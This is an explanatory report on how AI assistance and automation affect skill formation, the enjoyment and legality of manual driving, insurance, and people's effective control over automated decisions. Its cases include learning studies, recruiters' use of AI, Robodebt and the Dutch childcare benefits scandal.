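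Adults learning on the job can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster on average, although all of them completed the second task and four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

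Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors, repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
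| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three preserved learning. They took only a few minutes longer than handing everything over, and the least successful method was also the slowest. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the two people who scored 86% may have been unusually curious and might have done well with any tool. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people picked up in about half an hour, and those who scored low might have caught up with more practice.

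### Giving up sooner

Some people may do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. The researchers gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of problems, removed it without warning, and then gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so how often they skipped was a rough measure of persistence.

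In the first experiment, on fractions, people whose AI assistant had been taken away solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%. Those who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The group without AI therefore lost more of its weak participants.

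The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the assistant solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the comparison group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

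How people used the assistant mattered here too. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. Both kinds of user had done about equally well in the initial test, which makes it less likely that those who asked for answers were simply weaker at fractions, but they may have cared less about the task.

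These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants were paid the same however well they did. Someone who has just lost a convenient tool, and won't earn more by carrying on, may skip a problem out of annoyance. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI makes people less persistent in general.

Two other studies suggest that some losses last longer. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025) that Fan reviews, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than students who had studied in the traditional way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined an online mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Compared with problems that are hard for AI, students spent less time after the release studying the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve, and did worse on them in later supervised tests.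 In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on these same kinds of problem rose by 85%. Students using AI in the unsupervised tests would explain the difference, whereas a change in the students or the teaching would probably have moved both sets of results in the same direction.

### When people learn more with help

Other studies have found that people learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. They also enjoyed the work more. Again, the gains lasted for students who had used AI to explain things and faded for those who had used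 it to write the essay.

Differences in how long people spent on the work may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Contractor and Reyes's two groups spent about the same time on the task, and the students with AI wrote less and read more. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as possible, and students on the mathematics platform studied less. An assistant saves effort in all of these cases, but people learn more only if they use some of the saved effort to learn. The subject may also matter. A student can learn what gene editing is by reading a good explanation, but she probably needs a lot of practice to get good at adding fractions.

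Workers can also learn from an AI assistant's example. In a study of 5,172 customer-service staff, an AI system that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled staff. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) recounts that staff who had been using the system kept some of their improvement when it went down. They seem to have picked up the habits of better colleagues from the suggestions. The evidence comes from outages at one firm, but it suggests that help doesn't always make people worse. Unlike a pupil copying an answer, staff still had to choose a reply and deal with the customer's reaction.

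Experience may help people learn this way, at least in some jobs. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may be better at recognising clever phrases in a draft, and so remember them.

An older worry about calculators also turned out to be largely mistaken. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. This is a good reason to doubt that a tool which does some of the thinking must make people stupid. But a pupil using a calculator for a word problem still has to work out what to multiply by what, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem from a photograph. The calculator studies are therefore most reassuring about AI when learners still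 do the part of the work they are trying to learn.

### Fewer beginners

People can also miss out on a skill because nobody hires them for the work that teaches it. Junior staff traditionally do routine tasks such as first drafts, simple code and document searches. These tasks are useful to the firm and teach them the trade, but AI can now do many of them.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes two large studies of junior jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% relative to other workers, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied 280,000 firms and found that those adopting generative AI cut junior jobs mainly by hiring fewer juniors than other firms did, rather than by sacking the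 ones they had. Their senior employment barely changed.

These studies are fairly good evidence that junior hiring is shrinking in some fields, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause. Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. The studies also count jobs rather than skills. Training could decline more than hiring if the remaining juniors spend their days passing on what the AI wrote, or it could improve if firms give them harder work sooner.

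Brookings predicts a shortage of experts in about 20 years, once today's senior staff have retired. That is possible, but the prediction assumes that AI will still need human experts to direct it as it does now, and that nobody will find another way to train them. Meanwhile, firms may have trouble noticing the problem, because a memo that a junior analyst wrote with AI can look the same as one she struggled over alone.

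### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill matters when the tool that replaced it can fail or be withdrawn, or when a person has to check the tool's work.

For failure and withdrawal, a good deal depends on how often people have to manage without the tool. Let $A$ be how well they do with it, $K_0$ how well they did before it arrived, and $K_1$ how well they now do without it. If the tool is available for a share $s$ of the work, their average performance is $sA + (1-s)K_1$. Provided that $A$ is greater than $K_1$, they do better on average than before the tool arrived when

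$$s > \frac{K_0 - K_1}{A - K_1}.$$

In the Swedish figures, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. If years of AI support were to reduce unaided detection to 67%, screening would still find more cancers than it did before AI, as long as the AI was available slightly more than half the time. If the AI was available 99% of the time, screening would find 80.4% of cancers, and the lost skill would hardly show in the overall detection rate.

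An average can obscure how much harm a single failure does. If one supplier's system fails in every hospital at once, no nearby colleague will have kept in practice. The loss can also be much worse than a few missed cases when the task is urgent. A pilot whose autopilot fails may not have time to look things up, as the accountants did.

The formula also treats $A$ as fixed, which is reasonable only if the tool works alone. When a person has to check the tool, her skill is part of $A$. The radiologists in Sweden presumably learned to read scans before they had AI, and radiologists who never learned might catch fewer of its mistakes. In the Polish study, detection with AI was lower than it had been before AI was introduced. Taken at face value, those figures mean that the tool would not have been worthwhile even if it had always been available, but the other changes that winter make them weak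 evidence for that conclusion.

A skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. Liu and colleagues point out that hardly anyone needs to add fractions by hand, but pupils who don't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. Other skills may also depend on the routine parts of a profession, which can look pointless to someone who has already learned from them.

When people use AI, the skill they are least likely to develop may be the one they need to check its work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. This was slow, but it gave them practice at a skill needed to review AI-written code.

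## The enjoyment of driving and the freedom to drive

People can miss using a skill they no longer need. A passenger in a reliable driverless car, for example, may miss taking bends herself. Surveys suggest that people who enjoy driving expect automation to spoil some of the fun, yet most people who have tried driver assistance on real roads liked it. These findings are compatible because most people enjoy some of their driving but not all of it. For those who love driving, it matters a good deal whether they can still choose to drive.

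### Why the way of doing something can matter

Economists usually value a journey by what it achieves and the time, money and effort it takes. By that measure, a forty-minute trip in a driverless car is at least as good as a forty-minute trip in a manual car, since it takes the traveller less effort. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, argue that people also care how a result comes about, and that they get well-being, or "procedural utility", from the process itself.

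The evidence for this idea comes largely from research on fairness. In one study that Frey and colleagues describe, people involved in lawsuits chose between accepting an arbitrator's award and going to trial. Their decision depended much more on how fair they thought the arbitration had been than on the size of the award. Frey and colleagues explain such results by people's psychological needs to direct their own actions, feel capable, and have the respect of others. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, also apply the concept to activities that people value in themselves, which are more like driving than a court case is.

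Frey and colleagues accept that enjoyment can be defined as just another outcome, but point out that in practice economic models mostly include money and other tangible results. It matters more that an analysis includes enjoyment than whether it calls enjoyment an outcome. Procedural utility can also be negative, as when a driver in a traffic jam is directing her own actions but would gladly stop driving.

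In *Why We Drive* (2020), the philosopher and motorcycle mechanic Matthew Crawford makes a broader case for driving. He sees it as skilled engagement with the world, in which drivers feel the road through the car, judge what other people are about to do, and take responsibility for the result. He also worries that people carried around by machines will become more passive in general. His account of skill explains well why a good drive can be satisfying. His worry about passivity is less convincing, since people in cities with good trains have let others drive them for generations without any obvious loss of character.

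### Automation and identity

Some people want to do a thing themselves because it is part of who they are. Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni ran six studies on this in *Man Versus Machine* (2018), beginning with cars. They surveyed 150 Americans who had chosen and bought a new car and knew how to use a manual gearbox. Although 77% of them owned an automatic, those who identified more strongly as drivers were more likely to own a manual, even after accounting for how skilled they said they were and which gearbox they thought worked better. This is a correlation, and owning a manual may also lead people to see themselves as drivers.

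The other studies were experiments, mostly with imaginary choices. In one of them, 200 Americans imagined being keen cyclists who were buying a bicycle and could have a battery-powered motor fitted for free. When the bicycle was for commuting, 80% chose the motor, compared with 57% when it was for weekend rides.

People also seem to mind losing some parts of a task more than others. In another experiment, people who imagined being keen bakers were much less willing to borrow a bread machine than people not given that role, but the two groups were about equally willing to borrow a machine that only kneaded the dough. Leung and colleagues think this is because a baker can still take credit for a loaf if a machine did the kneading, but not if it did everything. In a fishing experiment, people who imagined that fishing was part of who they were chose an automatic rod less often (45% against 61%),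 even though participants generally thought it would catch more fish.

If drivers are similar, an enthusiast may welcome a car that parks itself but resent one that steers itself through bends. However, the motor in these experiments was imaginary and therefore easy to turn down, so they don't show how many people would refuse a real one when facing a hill.

### What drivers expect and what they report

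Several studies asked people about automated cars before they had used one. *Join the joyride before it's too late!* (Rossner, Scherer and colleagues, 2015) reports an online survey in which people tended to reject automated driving on curved roads, but over 90% could name at least one situation in which they could imagine letting the car drive. For *Autonomous Car Acceptance*, Ernst and Reinelt (2017) collected 100 questionnaires through two German car websites and found that the more people enjoyed driving, the less they expected to enjoy a driverless car. The effect was modest, as enjoyment of driving and beliefs about safety together explained only 18% of the variation in that expectation. Visitors to car websites also probably like driving more than most people do.

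Linehan, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Handing Over the Keys*, had 12 drivers try automation in a simulator built around a full-size Volkswagen Polo. The simulator behaved like an ordinary car in one session, and in the other it monitored their driving and took evasive action when it detected danger. In interviews afterwards, one of the main problems was a loss of agency and confidence. Unusually for automation, the driver still does the work while the system assesses and sometimes overrides her driving. This may therefore be more irritating than a car that takes over only the boring parts.

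People who drove partly automated cars on real roads were more positive. In *On-Road vehicle study of the experience of automated driving* (Cooley, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 2022), people who had never used such systems drove a Tesla Model 3 on a motorway with the automation on or off. They found driving with the automation on more enjoyable and less stressful. But this was a single drive in good weather, on a straight road with little traffic, conditions in which driver assistance works best and driving by hand is dullest.

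A longer study by some of the same researchers dealt with part of this problem. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, lent partly automated cars to 30 people in Utah for six to eight weeks. All of them were new to the technology and had a daily motorway commute of at least 40 minutes there and back. Fourteen had Teslas, and the rest had a Volvo, a Nissan or a Cadillac. At the end, 29 of them said how far they agreed with statements about the automation:

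| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I was able to relax | 83% | 17% |
| It made travelling more enjoyable | 62% | 17% |
| It reduced the stress of driving | 59% | 28% |
| It made travelling boring | 28% | 52% |
| It took the fun out of driving | 21% | 52% |

About three people liked the effect for every one who felt it spoiled the fun. Some of the relaxation came with reduced attention, as 69% said their minds tended to wander. The benefit also took time to appear. Among the 20 people who completed every survey, average agreement that the automation reduced stress rose from 2.85 on a five-point scale at the start to 3.35 after two weeks and 3.50 by the end.

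The study was small, and people who volunteer to drive an automated car for weeks may like the idea more than most people do. Those who had expected the automation to be useful also enjoyed it more. Nobody in the study drove a similar car without automation for the same period, so the pleasure of borrowing a new Tesla may have affected some of the answers. *Automated driving experiences, attention, and intentions following extensive on-road usage* (Sanbonmatsu, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) is a journal article on the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

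The gloomy expectations and the happy experiences probably differ for four reasons:

- **The road.** Rossner and colleagues' respondents disliked the idea of automation on bends, while Cooley and colleagues tested it on a straight motorway.
- **The purpose.** The drivers in Utah were going to work. Nobody asked them to give up a Sunday drive in the mountains.
- **The driver.** Car websites attract enthusiasts, whereas the Utah study recruited commuters.
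- **Experience.** The people who filled in the German questionnaires were guessing what a driverless car would be like, and people may underestimate how much they will like something new.

Another difference is that the German survey was about cars that do all the driving, while the drivers in Utah could turn the system off whenever they liked. They used it for more than 70% of their driving, and less when the driving was demanding. Their answers show that most of them liked having automation available, but not whether they would like having only automation.

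### What an hour of driving is worth

Suppose someone spends 220 hours a year commuting, an hour each working day, and another 30 hours driving for pleasure. A driverless car would let her read or sleep on the way to work, which she values at $10 an hour. On her pleasure drives she would rather drive herself, and as a passenger she would lose enjoyment she values at $8 an hour. These invented figures show how the gains and losses combine.

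| | Commuting | Pleasure drives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car always drives | +$2,200 | −$240 | +$1,960 |
| The car drives when she wants it to | +$2,200 | $0 | +$2,200 |

Even without the choice, she is much better off than she was in a manual car. The loss would outweigh the gain only if she valued her pleasure drives at more than $73 an hour. An enthusiast with the same commute who drove 150 hours a year for pleasure, and valued that time at $20 an hour, would lose $3,000 and end up $800 worse off.

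In general, let $h_i$ be the hours someone spends on journeys of type $i$, and let $g_i$ be what she gains per hour if the car drives, which is negative when she would rather drive herself. Compulsory automation is worth $\sum_i h_i g_i$ to her. Optional automation is worth

$$\sum_i h_i \max(g_i, 0),$$

because she uses it only where she gains. This can't be less than the value of compulsory automation, and the difference between the two is what the choice is worth to her, which is $240 a year in the example.

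Optional automation thus keeps both benefits, with a few qualifications. The $10 an hour assumes a driverless car. Driver assistance gives her less relief because she still has to watch the road. A driverless car that she can also drive herself needs a steering wheel and pedals, which are worth paying for only if they cost her less than $240 a year. Even optional automation may take away some of what enthusiasts value. Leung and colleagues note that the cyclists in their scenarios could have left the motor switched off, yet 43% of those buying a bicycle for weekend rides turned it down. Some may not have wanted to carry a battery up a hill, but others may have felt that having a motor at all would make the ride less of an achievement.

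Someone who drives by hand for only 30 hours a year may also become worse at it, and she would be practising on roads that other people use.

### Should manual driving become illegal?

In March 2015 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, told a conference that "people may outlaw driving cars because it's too dangerous". Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a friend of Musk, recounts in *Driving in the Networked Age* that Musk then clarified on Twitter that Tesla strongly favoured letting people drive their cars and always would. The two statements are consistent, since the first was a prediction about the law and the second was about what Tesla wanted. Hoffman went further than Musk and wanted to prohibit manual driving in most public places, keeping racetracks, special reserves and very remote roads for people who drive for pleasure.

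The main argument for a ban is that drivers endanger other people. The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, set it out roughly as follows. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. Society accepts the danger of cars because it wants the transport. Once a driverless car can provide the same transport with less danger to others, anyone who drives adds an unnecessary risk. The public already rejects such risks from drunk drivers, so Sparrow and Howard think it should eventually reject them from sober drivers too.

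The lawyer Michael Dorf reaches a similar conclusion in Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016). He agrees that driving can be fun and that the law lets people climb mountains and jump out of aeroplanes. The law also doesn't make everyone buy the safest car, and usually requires only that a car be safe enough. But what counts as safe enough changes as technology improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and nobody would now defend selling a car without them. A bad driver, unlike a mountaineer, also endangers other people on the road, most of whom didn't choose the risk.

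The comparison with drunk driving is weaker than it looks, because a careful driver doesn't become more dangerous when someone invents a safer machine, whereas a drunk driver is more dangerous than she would be sober. Society also loses very little by forbidding drunk driving. The safer machine gives the careful driver a way to avoid the danger she always posed, and whether she should have to use it depends on how great that danger is and how much she would lose by not driving. Sparrow and Howard's argument works only if the pleasure of driving counts for little, but society already accepts some danger for the sake of pleasure when it lets people go for a Sunday drive.

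Dorf asks whether a ban would be justified if driverless cars were ten times safer than human drivers, or a hundred, or a thousand. These numbers sound very different but make little difference to the answer. If manual driving causes harm $r$ per mile and a driverless car is $k$ times safer, replacing one with the other prevents

$$r\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

of harm per mile. That is 90% of $r$ when $k$ is ten and 99.9% when $k$ is a thousand. If a tenfold advantage doesn't justify a ban, a thousandfold advantage hardly strengthens the case. What matters more is $r$, the harm that human drivers still do.

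That harm can be estimated very roughly for the woman who drives 30 hours a year for pleasure. At 40 mph she covers 1,200 miles. Hoffman gives an American rate of 1.04 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so her chance of being in one on these drives is about 1 in 80,000 a year. If a driverless car avoided 80% of such crashes, roughly the reduction in serious crashes that Waymo's driverless taxis have shown, it would prevent one fatal crash per 100,000 such drivers each year. At $10 million per crash, that is worth $100 per driver, while the drives are worth $240 to her. The $100 leaves out injuries, which are far more common than deaths and could easily push the total above $240. Some of the harm would fall on her, though, rather than on other people.

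These figures are too rough to be conclusive, but they suggest that the benefits of driving outweigh the harms for some drivers and not for others, and a ban treats both groups the same. A careful driver who loves driving probably gains more from it than other people lose, while a reckless driver who doesn't much care for it probably doesn't.

Supporters of a ban also argue that driverless cars would work better without human drivers around. The cars could coordinate to avoid collisions and travel closer together, which Hoffman suggests could increase motorway capacity six to eight times. Sparrow and Howard add that people may learn to cut in front of driverless cars, knowing that the cars will always give way. This argument is strongest for motorways, where nobody is on foot. In towns, as Sparrow and Howard acknowledge, driverless cars would still have to deal with pedestrians, who can exploit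 their caution in the same way.

Hoffman also relies heavily on the time saved, which he thinks would be worth even more than the lives saved. He estimates that Americans spend 5.3 billion hours a year driving, though his figures of 210 million drivers and 101 minutes a day give about 129 billion. Either way, most of the time saved is a reason to allow driverless cars rather than to ban manual ones, because people who want that time back can use a driverless car without stopping anyone else from driving.

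#### Liberty, anxiety and privacy

Another argument against a ban is that some people would be frightened in a car they couldn't control, even if it was safer. Dorf compares them to people who are afraid of flying, whom the law allows to travel by car or bus instead, even though that is slower and more dangerous. He considers this fear a more serious harm than hobbyists' loss of enjoyment, but doesn't think it outweighs tens of thousands of lives a year. The fear might fade with experience. In the Utah study, average agreement with a statement about feeling anxious fell slightly over the weeks, though the change could have been due to chance.

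Privacy is a stronger objection to banning manual driving. Hoffman, who supports a ban, points out that a driverless car can't go anywhere unless its passenger enters a destination, and that it can record every journey. Passengers can't avoid this by leaving the car at home, as they could with a phone. He also asks whether the police should be able to control the route of someone they want to detain. Many ordinary cars already collect data about their drivers, but people can still buy an old car that records nothing, and a ban would take that option away. Hoffman expects people to demand rules about their data if manual driving becomes illegal, but it would be sensible to pass those rules before a ban.

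#### Milder restrictions

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, wants governments to welcome driverless cars and still let people drive, but she would be stricter about who may do so. Courts sometimes hesitate to take a licence from a repeat drunk driver who has no other way to get to work, and officials are often reluctant to take one from an old person who can no longer drive safely. Driverless cars would give both another way to get around, so the authorities could require everyone who drives to drive well.

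This looks like a better policy than a general ban, at least to begin with. Sparrow and Howard note that a small share of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes, so removing the worst drivers would prevent a disproportionate share of the harm without affecting most people. Because the worst drivers also drag the average down, a driverless car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. A ban at that point would make travel less safe for most people. Sparrow and Howard expect the technology to pass through this stage quickly, but a ban that came too early would still harm the people who drive best.

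Other restrictions could limit manual driving by place, as Hoffman's reserves would, or by car. Sparrow and Howard suggest banning manual driving only in cars that can drive themselves, which would let owners of older cars keep driving. Cars could also let people drive but intervene before a crash. This would preserve most of the pleasure and prevent some of the harm, although Linehan and colleagues' simulator study suggests that people may not enjoy being corrected by a car.

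In a September 2025 poll that Piper reports, 41% of Americans wanted their city or town to ban driverless cars and 28% wanted it to allow them. She thinks some of the resistance comes from a fear that governments will go straight from permitting driverless cars to requiring them. If she is right, talk of banning manual driving may delay the safer driverless cars that would justify such a ban.

### Would insurance end manual driving?

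Manual driving might disappear without a ban if it became too expensive. Sparrow and Howard argue that driverless cars will be cheaper to insure because they crash less, and that insurers will offer lower prices to people who give up the option of driving. The cost of keeping that option could then rapidly reduce the number of cars that offer it.

The first part is plausible, but a discount for driverless cars isn't a price rise for drivers. An insurer bases a premium mainly on the claims it expects to pay for that customer. If it expects to pay $800 a year for a typical driver and adds a quarter for costs and profit, she pays $1,000. At the same markup, a driverless car with 80% fewer claims would cost $200 to insure. A neighbour who switched to one would save $800 a year, but the driver would be no more likely to crash than before, so she would still pay $1,000. Her premium might even fall,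 because the driverless cars around her would avoid some of the collisions she would otherwise have had.

Many people could still give up driving because of the $800 difference, depending on how insurers charge for it. If the woman with the 30 hours of pleasure driving had to pay the full $800 extra to drive at all, she would give it up, since it is worth only $240 to her. But she drives only 1,200 of her roughly 10,000 miles a year by hand. If the insurer charged 10 cents a mile for manual driving and 2 cents for driverless travel, her pleasure drives would add just $96 to her bill, and she would keep them. A car that can drive itself would presumably record who was driving, which should make charging by the mile easy.

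Premiums for manual driving could rise in other ways:

- **Smaller risk pools.** As fewer people drive, insurers have to spread their fixed costs over fewer customers, and their total claims become harder to predict. This would matter most once manual driving had already become rare.
- **Adverse selection.** Suppose 80 careful drivers cost an insurer $600 each in claims and 20 careless ones cost $1,600 each, but the insurer can't tell them apart. The average is $800. If half the careful drivers switch to driverless cars, the average for those who remain rises to about $930, and the remaining careful drivers have to pay more although they drive as well as ever. But the effect would be smaller if insurers could monitor how people drive, and it would reverse if the careless drivers left first.
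- **Higher liability.** Sparrow and Howard imagine a court deciding that a driver was negligent simply because she took the wheel when her car could have driven more safely. She would then have to pay for crashes that nobody would blame on her today. Governments could also require drivers to carry more cover. Many American states require only tens of thousands of dollars of cover per injured person, far less than a serious injury can cost, so some of this increase would make drivers pay for harm that now falls on their victims.
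- **Less practice.** People who rarely drive may crash more often per mile.

Together these could make manual driving considerably more expensive. But only the third depends on a decision by courts or governments, and none of them follows just because machines have become safer.

The supply of cars may threaten the freedom to drive more than the price of insurance does. Sparrow and Howard point out that a car is cheaper to build without controls for a driver, and hire companies would prefer such cars. They noted in 2017 that Ford planned to launch a driverless car by 2021 with no way for a person to take over, but Ford missed that date. This makes little difference in a taxi, since the passenger wasn't going to drive anyway. But someone who buys such a car gives up the choice to drive it for as long as she keeps it. That is her decision, but if enough people make it, carmakers may stop offering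 cars that people can drive.

The history of gearboxes suggests how manual driving might disappear. Leung and colleagues recount that Spyker, a small Dutch maker of cars for enthusiasts, refused for years to offer an automatic because it thought skilled drivers wanted to change gear themselves. It eventually offered one because not having one was hurting its sales in China. Spyker was adding a choice, but a large carmaker has a reason to drop the manual version if few customers want it. Similarly, someone willing to pay $240 a year for a steering wheel can't buy one if too few other people want it. She could still keep an old car, and the average car on American roads was already more than 11 years old when Sparrow and Howard wrote, so manual driving would take a long time to disappear this way.

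## How people lose control over decisions that affect them

Employers, lenders and government agencies decide whether people get a job interview, a loan or a benefit. The people affected have some control only if they can ask why, argue or go elsewhere. Automation can weaken that control, and also the control of the officials and employees who supposedly make the decisions.

### Formal and effective control

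A person has formal control over a decision if the rules allow her to make it. She has effective control if she also understands the matter, has time to consider it, and can change the outcome.

Suppose a loan officer is allowed to overrule her bank's credit-scoring software. She handles 60 applications in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes half an hour, so she could check only 16 even if she did nothing else. If the software is wrong about three of the 60 and she chooses which ones to check at random, she will catch fewer than one mistake a day on average. She therefore has effective control over at most about a quarter of the decisions she formally controls.

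Four questions help to show how much control people have in practice:

| Question | The loan officer | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Can she understand the decision? | Only if the software shows its reasons | Only if the bank passes them on |
| Can she contest it? | Yes, if her manager will listen | Only if somebody has to consider her evidence |
| Can she override it? | Yes, when she has time to check | No |
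| Can she leave? | By changing jobs | By trying another bank, unless it uses the same software |

A system can be good even if the answer to some of the four questions is no. An airline passenger can't override the pilot, and wouldn't be safer if she could, but she chose to take the flight. Nobody can opt out of paying tax, so it matters more that people can contest a tax bill.

### How control drains away

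People seldom hand over a decision all at once. At the loan officer's bank, it might happen like this:

1. The software starts by giving advice. The officer reads the application, makes up her mind, and then looks at the score. After a few months she looks at the score first, and the bank starts filling in the decision box with the software's answer.
2. Managers ask for a written reason whenever an officer departs from the score. Agreeing with it requires no reason. An officer who overrules the software and is wrong has her name on the mistake, while one who agrees and is wrong can blame the software.
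3. Officers now rarely overrule the software, so the bank stops paying for the interviews and branch visits that gave them grounds to do so.
4. The experienced officers retire. Their replacements have never assessed a loan without a score.

The officers keep their formal right to overrule the software throughout. Each step is defensible. Asking for reasons is a good way to prevent favouritism, and the software may well be better than the officers were. The bank has a problem if it later wants to change course, or if the software makes errors that only someone who could do the work would notice. Automation bias makes the officers even less likely to catch such errors.

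### Recruiters who feel in charge

Something similar may be happening in hiring. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters about their use of generative AI. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they made the hiring decisions, but many used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise interviews. The AI was therefore shaping what counted as a good candidate before anyone compared candidates.

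One director said his team had used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. They didn't notice that the seventh item didn't belong, and ended up ranking candidates badly. This single account doesn't show how often AI changes the criteria unnoticed, but other interviews suggest that people often check AI output only lightly. A recruiter whose AI agent approves about 15% of applicants said she could "almost blindly" move those applicants to the next stage, yet she still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another recruiter, who passes AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, said that people very rarely look at the transcripts.

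Some of the recruiters also described the later steps. One said her company had set every department a goal of using AI more. Another, with a year's experience, was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared being unable to do her job without it.

Surati and colleagues spoke only to recruiters who already used AI, and they didn't examine whom the firms hired. AI may have improved some decisions. One participant was reluctant to consider a woman because a colleague knew her, but hired her after ChatGPT shortlisted her. But an applicant rejected because of a criterion the recruiters haven't noticed has little hope of contesting it.

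Keeping a person in the job doesn't guarantee that she stays in control. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of AI agents causing trouble at work. About a fifth of the scenarios they classified involved workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the agent, mainly where the agent assisted them rather than replaced them. Workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but that doesn't show how often such things happen.

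### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. According to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*, the system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

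To make the comparison, the system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman is out of work for six months, claims benefits and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a rate invented for this example), the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

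Averaging works for people with a steady income but not for those with casual or seasonal work, who are also especially likely to go on and off benefits.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging. Reports value the settlement at either A$1.2 billion or A$1.8 billion, probably because they count cancelled debts differently. The government later agreed to pay another A$475 million.

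The people who received these notices had little effective control. Many had to look for payslips from years earlier to prove they didn't owe the money. Even after the scheme ended, Community Legal Centres Australia complained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still gave little information about how a debt had arisen. Officials could have stopped the scheme much earlier. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government continued it for almost three more years. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice questioning the scheme's legality.

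The basic mistake was in law and policy. The government treated an average as proof of a debt, which broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, as APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, notes in an overview of the inquiry's report. A clerk following the same policy by hand would have got the same wrong answers. Automation made it easy to repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and removed the clerk who might have questioned it.

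The government could probably have afforded human checks. Spending two hours on each of 400,000 cases would have taken clerks about 460 working years. At A$100,000 a year, that is roughly A$46 million, less than 3% of the debts the government raised. But the checks would have helped only if the clerks had been free to reject the averages.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, often demanding tens of thousands of euros from a family. The government promised victims at least €30,000 each and resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The number of recognised victims later grew.

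Much of the harm came from a harsh reading of the law. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a family received €10,000 in benefits but couldn't prove it had paid the last €500 of its share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019, so parents could appeal but had little chance of winning. Investigators also treated all the clients of a suspect childcare agency as suspects, a practice that doesn't require automation.

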